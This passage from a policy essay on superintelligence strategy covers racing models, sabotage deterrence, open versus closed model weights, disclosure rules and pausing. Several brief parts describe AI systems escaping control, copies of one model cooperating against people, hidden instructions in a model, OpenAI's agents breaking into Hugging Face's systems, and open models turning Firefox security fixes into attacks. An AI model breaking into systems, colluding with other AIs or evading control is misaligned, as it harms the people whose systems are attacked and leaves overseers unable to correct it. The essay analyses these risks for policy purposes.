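up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same gap lets it cut the risk to 40%. A leader can thus make its lead go further by being less frightening to the team behind it.

If the launch risk is 30% when AGI becomes available and safety improves at the rates in Bostrom's main scenarios, a leader that spends its whole lead on safety can reduce the risk to about 27% with a lead of one month, 22% with three months and 17% with a year. A year's lead would be nearly as good as the 1.3-year pause that was best for people now alive, but far too short for someone who gives future generations full weight.

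The leader may instead keep racing to stay ahead, in which case a bigger lead would not improve safety.

### Luck and frustrated laggards

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace this assumption with one that leaves room for luck. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first team wins is

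exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A team that is 0.2 points ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20.

Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more tempting when a small gain in speed settles the race. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may relax, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners. At high decisiveness, the added risk from close rivals can outweigh the benefit of others relaxing, as in the original model. When luck matters more, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In the main illustration, the safer option changes at about m = 6.

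The Cold War has examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four. Better information might have prevented some of that rush. But when the Americans learned from Sputnik in 1957 that they were slightly behind in space, they sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

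Nobody knows how decisive a race to superintelligence would be. If AI keeps improving itself, a lead of a few weeks might grow until nobody could catch up, and m would be high. If progress depends on rare ideas, as Ord suspects it may, a team that is behind could still get lucky.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, start from a different assumption and so doubt that close races are always the most dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Losing is bad for a state, but a disaster is worse. In the original model, competitors choose once and then the race ends, but here a state can hold back now in the hope of winning safely later.

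The most dangerous competitor may be a state that is somewhat behind, dreads losing and could still win by deploying a system it barely understands. A state that is far behind gives up because even a reckless gamble would probably fail, while one that is level with its rival can be careful. If the laggard catches up, the risk of disaster falls when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough, but rises when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak.

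In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing which round would be the last. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. This is modest evidence of how people would behave in a real race, because a player in a laboratory game has much less to lose than a head of state.

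In the model of Stafford and colleagues, safety research can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version of the technology at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Just above 17%, the laggard can hold back. Research that cut the chance from 18% to 16% would therefore increase the total risk, even though the technology itself would be safer. This happens only near such thresholds, and a large enough improvement still reduces the total risk. The result is a reason to ask who will deploy sooner because of a safety advance, but a weak reason to do less safety research.

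### Does the danger itself hold racers back?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors won't slow down even when the danger is great. A catastrophe would hit everyone, whichever competitor caused it, so one who waits is no safer from a rival's mistakes. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect any competitor's decision, and they race as if the risk didn't exist.

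This reasoning is valid only if waiting does nothing to lower the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that waiting does lower it, and find that restraint is possible. In their model, two firms can each develop at any speed from zero to one, while safety advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Only the more advanced firm's capability affects this risk, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer.

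Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival advances. In the simplest case, the yearly risk is λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they can't keep each other at a safe pace, because either would gain by racing.
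- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but a safe pace is.
- If λ is between these values, either outcome can last.

Inside the middle range, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but neither will slow down alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. The leader refuses even this small loss because it would get only a short period of safety in return. It would slow down if it expected the rival to do the same once they were level. The more a rival's progress hurts a firm (the higher β is), the wider the range in which the firms' choices depend on what each expects of the other.

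Secrecy makes restraint harder here. If a firm can hide a new AI system for months, it can build a bigger advantage before its rival reacts, and in much of the middle range a long enough delay makes the safe pace impossible to sustain. This is consistent with the earlier finding that knowledge increases danger, because the two models concern different knowledge. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team learns how strong its rival is and then makes a single choice, whereas in the newer model a firm learns whether its rival has abandoned restraint and can respond.

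Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster costs a firm only its own lost profits. A risk that is "low" by this measure could be far too high for everyone else.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the harm from racing in a model where three laboratories divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. When they race, they go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximize their combined expected value, extends this to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

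Competing laboratories accept extra risk because each wants to win the commercial prize and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders in which these motives can be removed. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but not to the same pace.

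These figures depend on the assumption that competition is strong, so they aren't evidence of how strong it is. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then sets their sensitivity to the prize at whatever level makes them choose that share. The other motives in the model would explain less than a tenth of the pressure to go that fast. For real laboratories to go that fast, either the prize must matter enormously to them or they must underestimate the danger, a possibility the model leaves out.

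### Deterrence by sabotage

In these models, a competitor can respond to a rival only by changing its own plans. States can also attack the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this threat could keep states from racing to superintelligence at all. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The argument runs roughly as follows:

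1. If a state builds superintelligence and controls it, it can dominate every other state.
2. If it builds superintelligence and loses control, everyone may die.
3. Rival states therefore have a strong reason to stop the project in either case.
4. They can stop it, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.
5. Each state knows this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It says such a standoff could be the default, since states might drift into it without signing an agreement.

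The third premise is plausible, since it's hard to imagine the United States or China standing by while the other prepared to become unbeatable. Critics mostly attack the last two premises. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford lists conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective but are missing with AI: clear red lines, good visibility, and confidence about who attacked and whether the victim could hit back. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of superintelligence, adds that states may not find the threats credible.

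The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after missiles have landed, but a saboteur has to act before the superintelligence is ready, so it needs to know how close its rival is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the program running inside it, and if the final advance came from better software on existing chips, there might be nothing new to photograph. A government could bomb too early and start a war over an ordinary product, or wait for proof and act too late.

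*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes a more modest case for deterrence. It argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the task is to add stabilizing measures that make those threats a reliable deterrent. This is a good reason to want better communication and inspection between rivals, but it is weaker evidence that deterrence would hold, because a state with a strong motive to stop a project may still not detect it in time.

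Deterrence would also require states to leave their AI projects open to attack. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences because they might have undermined nuclear deterrence, and a state that hid or fortified its data centres could undermine deterrence in the same way. The threat of sabotage doesn't directly restrain companies within one country, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can't attack each other. It would slow their race only if their own government, fearing an attack from abroad, made them slow down.

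### How well the models fit 2026

The size of the lead matters in nearly all these racing models, but outsiders can't measure it well. Public rankings compare only released AI systems. Anthropic had better ones that it hadn't released, and its competitors may have had some too, so the true lead could be much larger or smaller than the rankings suggest. Even Gan's assumption of three frontier companies comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement.

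The gap between the United States and China is also hard to estimate. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between them to intensify as AGI gets closer. By 2022 the United States had restricted semiconductor exports to slow China's military use of AI. If Stafford and colleagues are right, such a policy could make the world safer by leaving a rival too far behind to try to catch up by taking risks, or more dangerous by leaving it desperate but still capable. Predicting which requires knowing the size of the gap, and openly published research and models make this harder because they can narrow it.

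Mistaken beliefs about how far ahead or behind a rival is can also drive a race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one first. Einstein, who had warned Roosevelt about the bomb, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

Enmity is probably stronger between countries than between companies. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a government that believes this has little reason to accept second place. The heads of American AI companies are commercial rivals, and few of them can think that a competitor's success would be as bad as human extinction. The model of Armstrong and colleagues therefore implies that a race between companies is safer than one between countries, if both races are equally close. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit is enough to make companies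 race even without enmity.

The leaders' public statements suggest that they see the problem much as the models describe it. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to pace the frontier, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. This is what one would expect from firms that would all prefer to slow down together but fear doing it alone. Critics suspect another motive, that government limits on AI development would protect the companies already in front.

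But their support doesn't show that restraint would last. In *Racing to the Precipice* too, every team would favour a rule that bound them all, and every team would neglect safety without one. The companies' actions are better evidence. Anthropic promised to wait before using a new model to improve later ones, but for much less time than it recommended. A company in a race would do the same, because it could not wait as long alone without falling behind. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

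## Openness: what to publish and what to keep back

If a developer publishes its methods or releases its finished models, competitors can catch up without repeating the work, leaving the developer no spare time for safety. But if it publishes nothing, it is asking everyone else to trust it with a technology that could make it more powerful than any government.

Openness means making public some part of AI work, and the effects depend on which part:

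- Published science tells other skilled teams how a method works, though they still have to get it working themselves.
- Source code saves them most of that effort.
- Data helps them train similar models.
- With the weights of a finished model, anyone who has enough computers can run the model and alter it.
- Safety methods help other developers make their own systems safer.
- Information about capabilities tells governments and the public what AI can do and how fast it is improving.
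- Information about goals tells them what a developer is trying to build, what values it trains into its AI and who makes the decisions.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, separates technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She considers papers and data less dangerous than code, because getting a method to work from a description alone is hard. That difference will shrink as AI gets better at turning descriptions into programs.

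Bostrom's paper on openness examines three ways openness could affect the transition to superintelligence. It could speed up AI development, make the race closer or involve more outsiders. He considers how each would affect the control problem and the political problem. He says little about model weights, which now matter more than code because training a frontier model costs far more than copying one.

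### Faster development

Publishing existing research lets more people use it straight away. The effect on later research is harder to predict, because companies fund research partly to profit from discoveries that competitors can't use. A law that made them give their discoveries away might lead them to invest less. They would still have some reasons to invest, because copying takes time, so whoever has an idea first can exploit it for a while, and staff who do original research are better at understanding other people's. An open company also finds it easier to hire, since the best researchers want to publish and become known for their work. Bostrom concludes that a laboratory that chooses to publish more would probably speed up progress slightly, whereas a general rule requiring openness could speed it up or slow it down.

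Faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already publish much of their work, so they gain less from further openness than people trying to make AI more capable. Faster progress could make the political problem easier or harder, because nobody knows whether the world would be better governed a few years later.

People now alive would get the benefits sooner, though. Suppose openness brings the launch forward by a month and does nothing for safety research. On the figures used earlier, about five million people would otherwise die in that month, and superintelligence might save many of them. But if the launch risk is 20% and falling by 10% a year, launching a month sooner raises it by about 0.17 percentage points, or 14 million expected deaths. If openness sped up safety research equally, the risk at launch wouldn't rise. So even someone who counts only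 living people needs to know whether openness would do more to speed up safety research or the development of superintelligence.

Bostrom gives all this little weight, because he doubts that somewhat more openness would change the speed of progress much.

### A closer race

He is much more worried about competition. When every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay close to the leader.

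Openness could make it impossible to pause for safety work if it shortens the leader's lead. Suppose that one part of the control mechanism can be built only after the rest of the AI works, and that it takes six months to design, build and test. A developer with a year's lead can finish this work and still launch first, but one with a three-month lead will end up three months behind, and a less careful team may already have launched. In the launch-date models, every month of safety work reduced the risk somewhat, but in this example a developer that has to stop after five months gains nothing because the mechanism is unfinished.

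A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include a careless one. If each has a 10% chance of being willing to launch without the control mechanism, the chance that at least one is willing is 41% with five competitors and 88% with 20. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on a common rule.

A close race also makes it harder to choose a safer system that performs worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that running costs fall tenfold each year, and at that rate a hundredfold handicap equals two years of lost progress. A leader far enough ahead could accept the handicap for a while and use the time to make the safe system faster, or to get other countries to agree not to run unsafe ones. A leader only a few months ahead would have to hope that its competitors accepted the same handicap.

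The effects on the political problem are more mixed. A close race makes it less likely that one developer will keep the benefits of superintelligence for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that if everybody has powerful AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest.

But a close race also makes a singleton less likely. A singleton doesn't have to be a dictatorship, since many people could share in its decisions, and it could solve problems that independent states can't. For example, engineering a microbe that devastates the natural environment may become cheap while protecting against one remains very expensive. With many independent powers, somebody would probably release one eventually, whether by accident, in a war or for blackmail. Competition could also be terrible for digital minds. Their owners would profit from making more copies until each one,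 working as hard as it could, earned only enough to cover its electricity and hardware. A country that passed laws to protect them might lose the business to another.

### Who has the last idea?

Openness also affects what kind of group is likely to win. In a footnote, Bostrom gives a simple model in which building AI takes k key ideas. Each researcher comes up with any particular idea at an average rate of r a year. A lone researcher who works for y years then has a probability of

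p = 1 − e^(−ry)

of finding any one idea, and p^k of finding them all. If n researchers work together in secret, they find each idea with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny),

so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed in that time. The table compares a group of ten with one person when ry = 0.1.

| Ideas needed (k) | Group of ten succeeds | Lone researcher succeeds | Ratio |
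|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.9% | 44 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.09% | 290 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.0008% | 13,000 |

When groups work in secret, each has to find every idea itself, so a small group has almost no chance if several are missing. If they publish their ideas instead, everyone can build on them, and the winner is whoever supplies the last one. A group of ten is then about ten times as likely to win as one person, however many ideas the AI needs.

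This matters because there may be many small groups. Suppose a group of ten competes with 1,000 lone researchers, and building AI takes five ideas. If everyone works in secret, the group has a 10% chance of success, while the chance that any of the lone researchers succeeds is below 1%. If everyone publishes, there is a 99% chance that the last idea comes from a lone researcher. Openness could therefore make it more likely that a tiny group gains control of the future, which is the opposite of what Musk hoped for.

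But the winner would also need enough computing power to use the idea. If suitable hardware is already common, a lone inventor might set off an intelligence explosion. If it takes a vast data centre, the inventor can only publish the idea, and whoever has the most hardware benefits. Bostrom therefore thinks openness would favour governments and the rich if hardware is the bottleneck, and small groups if ideas are. Recent spending on data centres makes a hardware bottleneck look more likely.

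He calls the model too simple to be realistic. It is also less informative about competition between large companies than about competition between companies and individuals. With the same numbers and k = 5, a secret group of 100 is almost certain to succeed, but only about ten times as likely to do so as a group of ten. Once AI does most of the research, n depends mainly on how many copies of the AI a company can run, so hardware would also determine who has the ideas.

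### The case for openness

Someone who fears the leading developer more than the race can accept most of this and still favour openness. Solving the control problem wouldn't restrain a chief executive who had the only superintelligence. If other people have comparable AI, they don't have to rely on the chief executive's good character.

The argument is even stronger for someone who mainly wants a decent life for herself. A future civilization might have so many resources that a tiny share would give her everything she could want, and a larger share would add little. So she would lose far more from being left out than from sharing with billions of others. Bostrom accepts that, if only living people count, this makes a close race easier to defend.

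Open weights alone might not spread power very evenly, because a company with a million chips can run far more copies than a person with one. But many companies and countries own computing power, and governments have some control over it. If it became the main source of power, the result might resemble today's unequal world, which many people would prefer to being ruled by one laboratory.

Secrecy can also make a project less effective. Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, argues that open societies develop better technology in a long peacetime rivalry, even though their adversaries can read what they publish. Some errors are "cherished", because powerful people would lose money or prestige if they admitted them. In open science, a young outsider can attack such an error in a journal, but in a secret project the dispute becomes political and the more powerful side usually wins.

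A company could easily cling to a mistaken belief that its system is safe enough to launch, since its revenue and its leaders' reputations might depend on it. Bostrom adds that people can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability. Users soon notice when a model can't write working code, but a hidden flaw may go undetected for years. If outsiders are less biased, their help should improve safety research more than it improves capabilities. Outsiders may also care more about safety, because the whole world benefits from it while the developer profits from capability. Most laboratories probably think they are unusually conscientious, and one that really is might do better without outside help.

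Kantrowitz's best example comes from codebreaking. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), objected to open research on codes. The agency feared that a few mathematicians with no access to its secrets would show foreign governments that their codes were weak, or invent codes the NSA couldn't break. As Kantrowitz points out, the NSA was assuming that foreign governments' best secret efforts would miss what a small open programme would find. If so, the NSA's own secret research might miss such discoveries too.

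His essay has few other examples, and some evidence goes against his view. Companies often develop successful products in secret. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking codes, years before academics published it. Kantrowitz accepts that secrecy can work for a short time, as in the new scientific organizations of the Second World War, whose members still had the habits of open science. He thinks secret organizations decay later, as people learn to use secrecy for their own advancement. A laboratory might stay secretive through a transition of a year or two without much decay. But one that has already been secretive for years may have decayed before the transition begins.

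Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He didn't want the United States to publish its weapon designs. He proposed open research programmes, kept separate from the secret ones, on questions such as whether missile defences could tell a warhead from a decoy. The public could then judge whether the defences would work without seeing the design of any real decoy. Similarly, a government could pay outside researchers to study how AI systems deceive their testers and publish the results, without publishing the most capable models. The case for scrutiny therefore supports openness about capabilities, safety evidence and goals much more strongly than it supports open weights.

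### Many copies with the same flaw

Some people hope that having many AI systems would make the world safer, because if one escaped human control, the others could contain it.

That would work best if the systems failed independently. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10% chance of a control failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If all ten are copies of one model with the same flaw, it is 10%. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, but openness moves them closer to the case of identical copies, because developers who can use somebody else's model have less reason to build their own.

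Even different systems might interact badly. In the Flash Crash of 2010, simple trading programs helped cause a sudden, unplanned fall in share prices. More capable AI systems could also cooperate with each other against people. Bostrom points out that humans competed with each other too, but this did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

A defender of openness could reply that even copies of one model might check each other if their owners gave them different goals, and that they could compete for customers as companies do. But companies behave tolerably partly because a state can punish them. If no state were strong enough to punish the AI systems, people might be like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, hoping for protection from whichever great power won. So the number of systems matters less than whether they differ and whether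 anyone can enforce laws against them.

### How quickly open models follow

Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake about them is much harder to correct than one about a closed model. A company that rents out access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Users also benefit greatly from open weights because they can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it not changing. Some safety research is also impossible without access to weights.

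A decision to publish a model matters less if somebody else will soon publish an equally capable one. AISI's study and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, give several estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones.

| Date of finding | Who measured what | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general ability | about 3 months |
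| May 2026 | Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking ability | 6–7 months |

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and several longer attacks on simulated networks. One of the attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model in July was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and got as far in the network attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed model. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its own tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure suggests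 that the gap may not have kept narrowing, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the trend is unclear.

A few months can also make a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models produced some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly worse than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). Kimi K3 also helped with attacks whenever the testers asked.

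The true gap may be longer than the table shows. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, though it notes that the private tests behind this estimate may have run open models on outside services that lowered their scores. Companies also have unreleased closed models. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

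In Bostrom's example, the control work takes six months. Competitors four months behind the leader would overtake it before it finished the work, but if they were seven months behind, the leader would finish a month before they caught up. Under his assumed rates of safety progress, those three extra months hardly matter, because a launch risk of 30% would fall to about 21% in four months and 19% in seven. A few months of secrecy could therefore be decisive if safety needs one large piece of work, but almost worthless if it improves gradually. The leader's closest competitor may also be another closed developer, which could be much less than four months behind.

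Even if a model's weights are secret, competitors can collect its answers and train their own models on them, a method called distillation. American officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the administration has threatened sanctions but has so far imposed no restrictions. Chinese models are popular with American companies because they are cheap and good enough. If distillation explains much of their progress, closed developers could increase their lead by controlling access more tightly, though they would also lose customers.

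### Giving defenders access first

During the lag, a closed developer can give a model with strong hacking abilities to trusted defenders first, then to more users as it learns how people misuse the model, and limit the most dangerous abilities to a small group. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems, before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

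The window is short, and publishing a repair can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. The developers had published the repaired code, and the difference between the old and new versions showed where the weakness was. Bostrom called openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", provided that it didn't reveal too much else, as the Firefox fixes did. If a laboratory finds a trick that defeats every developer's safeguards, it should tell the other developers first and the public after they have fixed them.

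Supporters of open weights answer that defenders need good models too, and that a company's list of trusted defenders will always leave some out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

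The arguments for open release and for staged access are each partly right. The Hugging Face case shows that an open model can help an organization that has the staff to use it. A hospital with old software and a small technical team gains little from being able to download the same model as its attackers. Staged access would protect it only if somebody used the extra months to repair the software that hospitals buy.

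Another defence of open release is that somebody else will soon publish an equally good model anyway, so holding one back delays the harm by only a few months. This is a good reason to release a model that is no better than those already available, but a poor reason to publish the first of its kind, because each developer who publishes strengthens the argument for the next.

### Protecting weights from theft

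Deciding to keep weights secret matters only if the developer can prevent theft. Weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them gets the benefit of a training run without paying for it. A hostile government that stole the weights could remove the safeguards, just as it could with published weights. It might also keep the theft secret, leaving the developer to believe it still had a lead.

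In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race in which capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions because it is ahead. If a follower catches up by stealing the leader's system, both drop all their precautions and the risk of disaster is 100%. Real developers would probably keep some precautions to satisfy their customers. But a developer that gave up the benefits of openness to protect its lead could still lose that lead to theft, and with it the ability to pause.

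The protection has to be in place before a developer trains a model it couldn't safely publish, because improving security later won't bring back a stolen copy. But better security can also help a company hide what it is doing, since the locks and access rules that keep out spies also keep out journalists, and perhaps employees who might object to their leaders' actions. If a government requires the strongest developers to guard their weights, it should make sure somebody independent can still see what happens inside these companies.

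### What developers should have to disclose

Openness about capabilities can make a race more dangerous by revealing who is ahead, as the racing models showed. It can also affect whether a government takes over AI development, because officials who know what a company's models can do can better judge when to intervene. Open code, by contrast, spreads the technology so widely that there may be little left to take over.

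Governments can't regulate abilities they don't know about, and when disclosure is voluntary, developers choose what to reveal, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. OpenAI favours a law on signs of recursive self-improvement. That law should also cover the abilities of models that companies use only internally, since those models are the most likely to build the next generation.

President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information forbade officials to classify anything in order to conceal crimes, inefficiency or mistakes. Kantrowitz remarks that this amounts to ordering criminals not to conceal their crimes. A law that lets a company decide which of its own failures to report has the same weakness, so inspectors need to see the original records, including those the public can't see.

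Secrecy can also protect wrongdoers in court. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification, says that prosecutors dropped some charges against Oliver North in the Iran-Contra scandal because the case depended on secret documents. It adds that needless secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests probably did much to make Americans distrust the Atomic Energy Commission. If an AI developer or regulator hid accidents, people might similarly not believe it when it said a system was safe.

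Laboratories should have to report serious incidents even when nobody outside has noticed them. A useful report would explain what the system did, which safeguards failed and how long people took to notice, so that other developers could check for the same problem. Until the affected companies had made repairs, the report could leave out details that would help someone repeat an attack. *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy* (1989) proposed limiting how long the government could keep information classified. Teller helped to invent the hydrogen bomb and accepted that military details had to stay secret. The same principle would suit incident reports. The regulator would get the full version at once, and the details withheld from the public would be published on a fixed date.

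American policy in 2026 fell well short of this. In August, the White House planned a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption is understandable while open models are weaker, but it means officials would review models that developers can still withdraw and skip the open ones, which nobody can withdraw after release. By October, the administration still hadn't published its framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it let companies share them with foreign governments. People would need to know both to debate the policy.

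### What to settle before AGI

The rule for publishing weights is the most urgent. Publishing the weights of an AGI would matter enormously, and a single developer could do it at any time. Nobody could undo it, whereas a developer that keeps its weights secret can still publish them later. So the default should be that nobody publishes the weights of an AGI until independent evaluators have tested it for dangerous abilities, including those that appear after someone removes the safeguards. This default leaves open whether AGI weights should eventually be published.

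A rule in one country would help only until foreign developers caught up. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips seem the most promising chokepoint, since a government can't confiscate a file from everyone who has copied it but may be able to limit who gets enough hardware to run thousands of copies. Any lasting rule would need both the United States and China to agree.

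Weaker models don't need such a strict rule. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that American laboratories commit to a regular schedule of open releases, each after an independent risk evaluation. In return, the law would let them cooperate on security without breaking antitrust rules. This would give users alternatives to Chinese models while the most capable systems stayed closed. The paper acknowledges that the range of models good enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow. That range could disappear as the best Chinese models improve, and laboratories shouldn't then publish a dangerous model just to keep to the schedule.

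Disclosure duties and security against theft also have to be in place before AGI. Both take time to set up, and a company that already has AGI might be able to resist inspectors it would have to let in today. Legislators can fix a badly written reporting rule much more easily than anyone can undo the release of a model's weights, so they don't need to wait until they know the ideal rule.

Most scientific papers and code can stay open for now. If AGI is still some years away, today's discoveries will probably have spread by then even if developers try to withhold them. But developers should agree beforehand on what would make them stop publishing, such as evidence that a method lets AI speed up its own improvement. The researchers who find such a method will want credit for it, and they may have only days to decide whether to publish.

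An AI's goals are the easiest part to publish. In 2016, Krakovna suggested releasing the code that defines what an AI tries to achieve, but not the code that makes it good at achieving it. The closest thing today is a document such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, though it describes what the developer wanted rather than what the model learned. It is more urgent to give inspectors enough access to check that a model has no secret instructions to serve somebody else.

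Bostrom notes that a developer could get most of the benefits of openness by publishing freely now and closing later, when secrecy matters more. But if it can close whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share superintelligence. To convince competitors that it will share, it has to make a promise that it can't easily withdraw. For example, companies could own shares in each other, so that each would still gain if another built superintelligence first.

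## Pausing: who could do it, on what trigger, and what can go wrong

A developer that keeps its lead can use it to pause. A pause stops some part of AI work for a while, with a plan to start again on a set date or once certain conditions hold. A ban has no planned end, so a pause that nobody knows how to end is in practice a ban. Developers can also slow down without stopping, as they do under the common limit on research in Gan's model.

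The effect of a pause also depends on which part of the work stops. If a company delays only the release of a model, the model can still do harm from the company's own computers, which is where the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began. If the company stops training, its existing models keep running. If it stops all internal use, a model can't help build its successor, but safety researchers can't study it either. Bostrom argues that a pause is most valuable just before launch. He assumes that researchers have the finished system to work on, so he means delaying release while safety work continues inside the company.

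### A front-runner spending its lead

The simplest pause needs only the consent of one company's leaders. Bostrom imagines a developer that is ahead when AGI becomes possible and uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. The pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent.

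A pause by a single company can't last long. Bostrom puts the present lead at a few months and thinks it unclear who holds it. In a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. At the rates of safety progress in Bostrom's main scenarios, six months would lower a launch risk of 30% to about 20%. That reduction is well worth having, but someone who thinks a 20% risk intolerable will want a longer pause than any single company can provide.

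A competitor might agree to pause too if the evidence of danger were clear enough, and the pause could then last until the next competitor caught up. But a company may be wrong about being ahead and discover after pausing that a less careful rival has already launched.

### A government moratorium

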